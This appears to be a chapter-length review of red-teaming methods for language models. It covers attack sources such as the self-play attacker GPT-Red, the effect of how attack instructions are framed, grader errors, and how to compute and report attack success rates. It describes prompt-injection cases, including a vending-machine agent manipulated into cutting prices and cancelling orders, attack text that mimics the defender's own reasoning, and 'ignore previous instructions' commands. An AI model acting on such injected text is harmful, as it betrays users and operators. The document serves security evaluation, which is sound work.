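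A model that reads the words in an image correctly may still be unable to act on them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* therefore includes a check that keeps the page the same and varies whether the user forbids or permits the operation it describes. Gemini rarely carried out the operation from an image when the user had forbidden it, but did so every time when the user permitted it, so its earlier resistance can't have been due to an inability to read the image. Qwen also acted on images more often with permission, but still much less often than on text, so difficulty in reading or carrying out the instruction may explain some of its failures.

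The wording of the request must also stay the same. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud et al., 2026) tested 313 harmful requests as text alone, with an unrelated harmless image, and inside several kinds of attack image. The first two conditions had little success on most of the models, which indicates that the increase in success came from the attack images and not just from the presence of a picture.

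Even with these controls, small layout details affected the results. On Gemma 3 4B, two versions of the same attack with different padding and borders differed by 19 points in ASR. Chen and colleagues found that in some of their comparisons, changing the number of pictures in an image had also changed how visible the harmful text was. When they kept the text equally visible, the number of regions in the image had no detectable effect. A red team that compares two image attacks should check that both are equally legible before concluding that one technique is better.

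For combination tests, the tester should also remove the image or swap it for another. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) does this with pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. In its three main models, the number of pairs judged correctly fell by 29% to 67% without the right image. The models evidently used the images, but they still judged some pairs correctly without them. A correct answer on those pairs is poor evidence that a model can recognise harm in a combination.

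Tests of third-party instructions in images also need the run without an attack that measures benign utility. *MIRAGE* (2026) finds that all five mobile agents it tests are vulnerable to instructions in content posted by other users, but acknowledges that it has no such baseline. Some of the wrong actions could therefore be ordinary mistakes in reading the screen. The tester should first check that the email assistant can find the total on the clean invoice, and then on the altered one.

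Voice products need the same baseline, measured in the conditions where people will use them. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary tasks for voice agents, compares clear American speech on a quiet line with a realistic call that includes varied accents, background noise and interruptions. It also adds noise, accents and turn-taking separately to show which of them causes a failure. A red team could test the email assistant with both harmless dictated requests and attacks under each of these conditions.

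## Who writes the attacks and what they are told

A test case for the email assistant specifies a user's request, an entry point and a goal for the attacker, but not the attack itself. To get attacks written, the owner could hire security specialists, ask staff in the Lagos office to write in Yoruba, hold a contest with prizes, or use another language model. Different kinds of attackers tend to find different failures, and the instructions they are given also affect what they find.

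### Five sources of attacks

| Source | What it tends to find | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Failures that take knowledge of the product or of a field such as biology | Skilled people's time | Harms outside the team's own specialities |
| Native speakers | Harms and phrasings that translation loses | Recruitment for every language and dialect | Attacks that need technical skill |
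| Public contest | Many attacks by people with different habits | Prizes, a platform and staff to settle disputes | Scenarios that participants choose not to attack |
| Prompted model | Large numbers of variations on known attacks | Computing time | New kinds of attack, and requests the model refuses to write |
| Trained attack model | Attacks fitted to a particular target, in large numbers | A long and expensive training run | Anything its training scenarios leave out |

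Expert teams are most useful when a product is new or its subject is specialised. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes scientists assessing how well the company's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, which few general testers could judge. Outside experts also reduce the real or apparent conflict of interest when a company tests its own product.

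Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found payments ranging from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by a cybersecurity professional. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest, offered less than $5 in prize money for each successful attack, but that excludes the cost of building the scenarios and running the models. The number of participants is a poor guide to how much expertise a contest brings in, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, as Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge.

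Individual skill matters just as much among native speakers, as the wide variation in the isiZulu testers' results showed. Attack models are not yet an obvious replacement for human testers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents an attack model that accepts new goals in ordinary language, but its developers did not explicitly train or evaluate it for attacks in languages other than English. Some of its attacks used other languages anyway, because the examples it started from suggest switching languages as a disguise.

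Prompting an ordinary model to write attacks takes the least preparation. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Some models also refuse to write attacks. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off their attacking model's reasoning step because the model refused when the step was on.

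### How practitioners work

Academic red teams seem to draw on few of these sources. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. Twelve had created their own collection, ten had reused someone else's, and 19 of the 22 tested only single messages. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from another field on red teaming, although one said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

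Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They aimed for attacks that succeeded often, covered much of the space and differed from each other. The other two treated red teaming as a problem of recognising bad output, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

Reusing a prompt collection saves work and makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it brings in its creators' ideas about harm. Several participants had taken prompts from AdvBench or BeaverTails, two widely used collections. One participant found that BeaverTails listed more than 100 harmful actions but most of its sentences reworded the same few, so a red team could run thousands of such prompts and test only a handful of ideas.

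Participants also made choices that the results don't show. One participant took prompts from an existing collection and focused on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another participant's team built its own collection on stigmas. The team asked people for examples and read papers, then kept the examples that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. That participant used a language model to cover many topics and had people write subtler prompts, a combination that would suit the email assistant well.

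These interviews provide little evidence about how companies test agents. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, but only three took part, while fifteen participants were PhD students. They also excluded work on images, code and security exploits when recruiting. Outside researchers, unlike company teams, can lose access to the models they test. One participant's lab lost its access to OpenAI's models after its red-teaming prompts broke the terms of use.

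### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, because human exercises take a long time to design and can't supply enough attacks for training. It started from GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Wallace and colleagues describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

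1. The training system picks a scenario, such as an agent working through a mailbox, and a defending model.
2. It picks one untrusted item that the attacker may edit, such as the body of an email, and sets a goal, such as getting private data sent to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
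5. The defender carries on with the user's task, with the edited item in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
7. The system updates both models and starts again with another scenario.

In step 3, the attacker can get much better feedback than an outsider would. GPT-Red sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words as well. Attacks found this way can still work under less favourable conditions. For example, GPT-Red targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

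GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate with training. Early on, it wrote blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote text that looked like the defender's own reasoning, and the defender acted on it. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent products, so few other red teams could repeat it.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

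OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of the scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to its announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison in terms of average attack success rate, not the share of scenarios.

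Much of the gain came without any special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. Training helped most on difficult tasks. In a set of ten tasks that required making a coding agent leak data, ordinary GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

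The human figure probably understates what people could do if assigned to the job. Contestants could move freely between 13 anonymised models and dozens of scenarios, so some combinations got much less effort than others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also gives two general reasons for caution. Contestants range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the average. Automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so a comparison per attempt can make them look worse than they are, even if they find more failures or find them sooner. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same scenarios and report each side's time, money and number of attempts. GPT-Red also had the advantage of training against OpenAI's earlier models, although the scenarios were new to it.

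Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not try. This caveat matters because people had already done much of the creative work in the comparison by choosing the task, the entry point and the goal. For example, they had come up with the idea of a marketing email that makes an assistant hide a contract deadline. GPT-Red had to find text that worked within that setup. A flaw like EchoLeak, which depended on the product's display, would have been outside it.

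GPT-Red has also had more training on prompt injection than on long conversations or requests that a model should refuse. Its success in the Arena is therefore little evidence of how well it would find, for example, a ten-message conversation that ends in a threatening letter.

### Why one defender narrows the attacks

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Perez and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when most of their trained model's questions came to include the word "invisible". This happens because, when the reward depends only on success, training makes a successful attack more likely to recur and gives no extra reward for finding a different one.

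Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing with small open models. An attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training favoured attacks that scored above their group's average. The defender, Phi-4-mini, was also trained to refuse attacks that had succeeded against it.

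To measure diversity, Tava used a program that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each harmful request *b*, *d* is the average distance between the attacks on that request. The share of diversity that the attacker kept is then

diversity retained = Σ *d*(*b*, trained attacker) / Σ *d*(*b*, untrained attacker),

where both sums run over the same requests. A value of 1 means no overall change. After 12 rounds, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. A red team that watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

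In two of the runs, diversity rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level before falling, so an early check would have missed the loss. The evidence is limited to three runs on 26 requests from AdvBench, and Tava used interim results to decide when to stop, so the final figures are somewhat less certain than their error margins suggest.

OpenAI addressed this by training GPT-Red against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to probe each for its particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues tested this with an early version of GPT-Red and nine defenders that did not change during training. Attacks that had worked on one defender often failed on the other eight. This shows that the attacker was adapting to its target, but not how many different strategies it used. The claim that the finished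 GPT-Red is diverse rests on the researchers' reading of its attacks, and Tava's experiment did not include a version with several defenders for comparison.

The owner of the email assistant has only one product to defend, and an attacker trained only on that product could easily produce hundreds of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Practising on other models would reduce this risk, as would hiring people with different backgrounds.

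### What the instructions contain

Attackers of every kind start with some statement of what to look for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions differ:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
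| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or detailed categories with criteria |
| Expertise | No requirement, or licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct software access to an agent |
| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethics |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A verdict afterwards, or a score during the attack |
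| Format of findings | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a set number of queries |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person separately |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to public spirit; rewards for models |

Human testers and models often receive opposite rules of conduct. Human testers may be told not to delete data or shut down a service, while models are commonly told that no legal or ethical limits apply, to stop them from refusing.

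Feffer and colleagues then tested some of these differences. They took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each set at three levels of detail for each of three kinds of harm: harm to autonomy, physical harm to body or property, and harm to mental health. For physical harm, the broad version mentioned only physical harm, the intermediate version mentioned loss of life, and the specific version added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

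This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks in total. It improved them with PAIR, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the target's answer and a score. Another model graded the replies. After Feffer and colleagues removed failed responses, 20,812 results remained, with the following ASRs per attack:

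| Property of the instructions | ASR |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / at an intermediate level / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The small recovery for specific instructions came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rates were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell with each step. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks written from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, and those written from either narrower version succeeded about 5% of the time. Naming a well-known danger in the instructions probably led to attacks that the model's safety training covers well.

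Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may restrict it or prompt it to refuse. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker use what it already knows, long ones add useful context, and medium-length ones restrict the attacker without helping much.

The evidence for specificity is stronger than for the other three properties because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied it within every template. Examples appeared only in the instructions from Anthropic and the UK institute, and definitions only in those from Meta and the UK institute. Any other difference between the five texts could therefore look like an effect of examples or definitions. For instance, Gray Swan's text was written for professionals breaking into computer systems, and a rewritten version included an instruction to search for exposed files.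 That may well be a poor way to make a chatbot misbehave, regardless of the text's length or whether it had examples.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed frontier model. When they analysed this model alone as the target, length no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.33), though the other three properties did. When the model wrote the attacks instead, specificity and length remained significant, but the overall tests for examples and definitions were not (p = 0.08 and 0.18). Both became significant when the analysis no longer adjusted for differences between the five templates, but this is weak evidence that they have an effect because those differences are the main alternative explanation.

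### How much the instructions decide

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage "is largely a design decision, not a discovery". This must be right in one sense. If the email assistant's testers hear only about stolen contracts, they are unlikely to look for summaries that insult a colleague, so finding none would be weak evidence that the assistant doesn't produce them. The interviews support this, since participants decided which harms mattered before they tested anything.

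However, the simulations support a weaker claim than "largely". They measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attackers found. In a few side-by-side examples, changing the instructions also changed the content of the attacks, but Feffer and colleagues offer these only as suggestive evidence. Some of the variation between kinds of harm may also come from the target models, which may resist requests about physical harm better than requests about other harms.

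The comparison with the choice of target also depends heavily on which targets are included. In the main analysis, which used five targets that were all fairly easy to attack, moving to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and moving to a different target by 1.31. On these figures, the instructions look nearly as important as the model. Adding the frontier model as a sixth raises the typical factor for a change of target to about 5.7, by the same calculation. Without it, the instructions, kind of harm and target together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

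The main simulations also used only one attacking model and one method, PAIR. Another method might depend more on its opening instructions, or quickly depart from them. No people took part, although all five templates came from exercises for people. An experienced tester might ignore an unhelpful definition that a small model would follow.

The instructions therefore partly determine coverage, mainly by leaving some harms with no attempts at all. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them along the 13 dimensions. A red team could also give different instructions to different testers. For the email assistant, one group might try to get the contract sent to an outside address while another looks for any way to harm the user or the company. Failures that only the second group finds would show what the narrower instructions left out.

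### Public participation

If a few people at the developer choose which harms to test for, they may overlook those that matter to users. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose that public bodies organise red-teaming exercises open to ordinary residents. They argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's own categories of harm, and that standard lists of risks are too general for a particular country or use.

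In late 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran an online exercise that any adult living in the country could join, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second exercise later that year, held in person at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software that four companies had submitted. Singapore also held a challenge in late 2024, on bias in nine Asian countries.

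Choosing the highest scorers gives the second exercise more skilled attackers, but it may lose some of the variety that justified opening the first one to everybody. Someone who is good at extracting film spoilers won't necessarily notice that an office assistant misreads messages from people writing in a second language.

Participants also had limited influence over what counted as harm. The organisers set the three scenarios in the online exercise, and in the second they gave the teams six categories from an existing list of risks. But they also asked the teams to assess how useful that list was, so participants could object to it. Letting residents propose scenarios before the attacks began would better answer the criticism of developers' categories.

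Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises could help small companies that have no red team of their own, and that most countries developing AI could run them. Their paper mainly describes how the exercises worked, and does not report how many failures they found that in-house testing had missed. An organiser could measure this by giving a public team and a company's own team the same application, instructions and number of hours, then comparing the failures each team found.

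## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Comparing a public team with a company's own team requires deciding which attacks worked. A program can check the outbox to see whether a contract was sent to an outside address, as the attacker wanted, but a person or a model has to read a reply to judge whether it is the threatening letter in Yoruba that the attacker asked for. Each kind of grader makes different mistakes, and these can change the success rate as much as testing a different model does.

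### Programs

A program that inspects the mailbox gives the same result every time, but its rule can be wrong. The outbox check misses leaks like EchoLeak, and it would also record a false success if the user had asked the assistant to send the contract to an outside lawyer. Testers can catch some of these mistakes by running the program on a few mailboxes for which they know the right answer.

Programs are much less reliable at judging text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how early jailbreak studies counted a reply as a success unless it began with a phrase from a list of refusals. This method counts nonsense as a success, and it can also count a polite refusal that doesn't begin with a listed phrase. Vij and colleagues found that models tend to avoid direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi.

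Whether a program or a model grades the responses can change which of two target models appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that graded the same jailbreak both ways. A rule-based program gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

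### Models that judge text

Most jailbreak studies now use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, giving it the request, the reply and often a rubric. Mu compared six of these graders on human-labelled English replies. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions, finds the sentences that answer each one, and adds up their scores. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies in a set of 400 and 95.2% in a set of 330, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. JADES's developers built the larger set, but JADES also ranked first on the smaller one, which a rival grader's developers built.

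When few attacks succeed, accuracy can make a grader look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a grader that called everything a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time. Its other scores imply that it flagged about 85 replies as successes, of which 30 were harmless, and missed 18 real successes. It would have reported an attack success rate of 26%, close to the true rate of 22% only because many of its errors cancelled out.

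Stricter graders make the opposite mistake and miss successful attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if three model graders agreed that the reply complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, this method counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes, and 33% in biology. Overall agreement was 89.0%, which may be slightly too high because people rechecked only the cases where they had disagreed with the graders.

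Timm and colleagues argue that these misses do not affect comparisons between models because the miss rates were similar, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. This is a fair defence for those two models, but attacks on the Claude and GPT models in the same check rarely succeeded, leaving few successes from which to measure a miss rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders against 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. One was HarmBench's grader, which Mu found to be 88.3% accurate on the larger set, but here its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful requests.

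The difference probably comes from which replies people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another grader had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, and that grader had misjudged every harmless reply that remained. The result therefore measures how well graders handle doubtful cases and is weak evidence of their accuracy on an ordinary mixture of replies. Using several graders did not reliably prevent errors, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

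### Other languages, speech and images

Model graders have more trouble in low-resource languages. For *TukaBench* (2026), Akinode, Li and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies in six African languages as a refusal, a jailbreak or a deflection (a reply that misses the request). GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label for 65.1% of replies overall, with 79.8% agreement in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. Overall agreement was higher for Gemini 3.5 (69.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (68.2%), though both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. Some of these disagreements would not change the attack success rate, because mistaking a refusal for a deflection doesn't affect the number of successes.

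The language in which a grader reads a reply can affect its verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave GPT-4o the same replies in the original language and in English translation. With translation, the share it labelled harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7% for Lao and from 48.7% to 51.3% for Haitian Creole. The Lao increase is a difference of seven replies out of 75, and the translation may have changed the meaning of some replies.

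Model graders can be unreliable even in well-resourced languages. In the government exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, the model grader and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, the grader accepted harmful content that followed a warning. Researchers have been slow to check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 language-technology papers that mentioned model graders, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those 33 relied on a single grader.

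Speech adds less difficulty if the grader is reading a well-resourced language. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio models with spoken requests in English, German, Italian and mixtures of these. On 180 replies, the grader agreed with people 85% of the time, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other (86.7%). It almost never confused a refusal with a jailbreak. The hard cases were replies that could be either a jailbreak or a deflection, and how these are labelled affects the attack success rate.

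For image tests, the red team also has to decide whether to show the grader the image as well as the reply. The text of the reply is enough to judge whether the assistant wrote a threatening letter, but the grader also needs the photograph to judge a harm that depends on it. The team should check the grader's verdicts on such cases separately.

### People

All these studies use human judgement as their reference, but people disagree too. The annotators whose labels Mu used had an agreement score of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between two of Timm and colleagues' annotators was 0.80 on a similar scale. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

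People may also judge replies by different standards. Annotators graded the Cantonese replies from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping was harmless there.

The choice of labels can also change the conclusion. Marx and Dunaiski labelled every reply by hand as harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request. When they combined the harmless and unrelated replies to their single prompts, the effect of language on harmful output was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.089). A red team therefore has to settle its labels before it starts grading.

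For the email assistant, it would be sensible to have a program check what the assistant does, a model judge what it writes, and native speakers review a sample of the model's verdicts in each language. The sample should include replies the model passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only flagged replies would reveal false alarms but not how many successful attacks the model missed.

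### From verdicts to a rate

Suppose the red team makes *k* attempts on each of *n* scenarios, and let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* on scenario *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed. The two most common rates are then

ASR per attack = (1 / *nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ

ASR within *k* attempts = (1 / *n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ.

The maximum in the lower formula is 1 if any attempt on that scenario worked. ASR per scenario is also the share of scenarios with at least one success, but people often report it without a fixed attempt budget. In a public contest, where participants try some scenarios far more than others, the metric shows only how many scenarios somebody broke.

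Some papers report another figure, the share of scenarios broken by the single best attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the name "Top-1" both for this and for success within *k* attempts, so a reader needs the formula to know which one a paper reports.

If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

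1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.5%, this gives 7.2% for 15 attempts and 39.4% for 100. But scenarios are rarely equally hard. Suppose instead that 10% of them have *p* = 5% and the rest can't be broken at all. The average for one attempt is still 0.5%, but the rates for repeated attempts are very different:

| Attempts on each scenario | Every scenario has *p* = 0.5% | 10% have *p* = 5%, the rest zero |
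|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.9% |

In the uneven case, the attacker soon breaks nearly all the weak scenarios and gains nothing from further attempts on the others. A published average of 0.5% fits both columns, so it is not enough on its own to work out what a persistent attacker would achieve. The 15-attempt benchmark scores showed the same pattern. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4% if the email assistant resembles one of the weak scenarios, and zero if it resembles one of the others.

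Real attempts are seldom independent either. Rewordings of one idea tend to fail together, so extra attempts raise the chance of success by less than the formula implies. They can raise it by more if the attacker adapts after each failure.

Repeated attempts also multiply the grader's mistakes. Suppose no attack works, but the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, as the one in *AI Security Leaderboard* did. If its errors were independent, it would report at least one success in 30% of scenarios after 15 attempts and in 90% after 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. A red team that reports success within many attempts should have people check the flagged replies,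 or at least require more than one flagged reply per scenario before counting a success.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are comparable if their underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR estimates its own probability accurately. As a medical analogy, they point out that nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

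In one of their examples, a 2023 study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method, which varied the model's settings, and 31% for a rival called GCG. However, the new method had 392 tries at each request, while GCG had one. With a 1% chance of success per try, 392 independent tries would give a 98% chance of at least one success. GCG produces 500 candidate attacks as it runs, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them.

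Baseline comparisons often have the same problem. Another study gave each jailbreak about 50 tries but sent the plain harmful request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each to one of that study's target models, Llama 2 7B, set to give highly varied answers. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, and the highly varied output may have caused more replies to be wrongly counted as successes, so 83% is only a rough baseline. Any jailbreak should still have to outperform the plain request with the same number of tries.

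Another experiment shows why the varied answers mattered. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the model's output more random, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most of the settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 tries were enough for many of them to succeed at least once.

The requests used in a test may not call for a prohibited answer. The study with the plain baseline used 160 prompts that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not in two. They considered the other seven borderline, often because the prompts asked whether the model could do something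 rather than asking it to do it. The study had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such a rate is meaningful only if someone has checked before the test that a helpful answer to each prompt would be a failure.

It is also risky to conclude that a system is weaker on one kind of harm than another, because one set of prompts may be easier. Drawing both sets from real user requests would make the comparison valid, but only for everyday use, not for a determined attacker.

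Grader errors can create a difference where none exists. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*),

where *t* is the share of real successes that the grader catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In one example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But on one system it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, and on the other the figures are 76% and 16%. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a harmless way of responding that graders often mistook for compliance and that other models rarely showed.

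If the team has measured *t* and *f* for each system, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*α* = (measured ASR − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

This gives 50% for both systems in the example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. That removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the grader missed, so with a grader that misses 23.6% of successes, the result would be about a quarter too low.

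Attack success rates (ASRs) are even harder to compare across different applications. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that prompts for a bank's chatbot have to concern banking, so its ASR is of little use for comparison with a product tested on another subject. The review also warns that an ASR comes from one session and may not be reproduced in the next, and suggests repeating the test to get a more stable figure.

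### Holding the test fixed

A developer could reply that most of these objections disappear when they use a rate only to track one product. If the scenarios, attacks, attempt budget and grader stay the same between releases, a change in the rate should reflect a change in the product, even if the rate means little by itself. This is a good reason to keep the test fixed, and doing so does remove the problem of mismatched budgets and prompts.

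But Chouldechova and colleagues note that a fixed test stops working if its contents end up in the training data of a later version, because the attack success rate can then fall without any general improvement. The grader's errors may also change with the product's style. If an update makes the assistant open more of its replies with a warning, a grader that misses harmful content after warnings will count fewer successes even if the replies are just as harmful. The team needs to recheck a sample of verdicts for each release and withhold some scenarios from the developers. A rise in the rate is easier to trust than a fall, since people can read the new successes one by one.

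Two tests must define the harm in the same way to be comparable, but they don't have to be identical. An English test and a Yoruba test, for example, need different wording and different graders.

### What a report must state

A red team that only wants to show that a contract can leak does not need a rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such findings from their criticism. If the team does publish a rate, readers need at least the following to interpret it. The details are invented:

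| What to state | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | Any part of the contract reaches an outside address, whether or not the summary is correct |
| The target | Release and model version, settings, tools, and which filters were on |
| The scenarios | 40, written before the attacks began, half in English and half in Yoruba |
| The attacker | A stranger who can send one email per attempt and revise it after practising on a trial account |
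| Attempt budget, unit and counts | 15 attempts per scenario; 9 of 600 attempts succeeded, in 4 of 40 scenarios |
| The grader and its errors | A program that monitors outgoing traffic; false alarms and misses in each language, from a stated number of human checks |
| Repeat runs | Three, with the rate for each |

The counts let a reader calculate both the ASR per attack (1.5%) and the ASR within 15 attempts (10%). Listing the nine successes by scenario would also show whether they were spread out or came mostly from one weak point.

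## Measuring how much of the attack space was tried

The invented report on the email assistant gives a success rate, but readers also need to know what the red team left out. Every attack was an email in English or Yoruba meant to make the assistant leak a contract. The team sent no scanned invoices or voice messages, and it never tried to make the assistant hide a deadline. Coverage is the share of possible attacks that a test includes, and the team has to measure it separately for harms, entry points, languages, input forms and attack techniques.

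### What the team tried and what worked

A technique here means a way of building the hostile text, such as claiming authority over the assistant, whatever the text asks for and wherever it appears. Suppose the team had drawn up a list of each kind before it started:

| | On the list | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Entry points | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Languages | 20 | 2 | 1 |
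| Input forms (text, image, audio, video) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Techniques | 34 | 12 | 4 |

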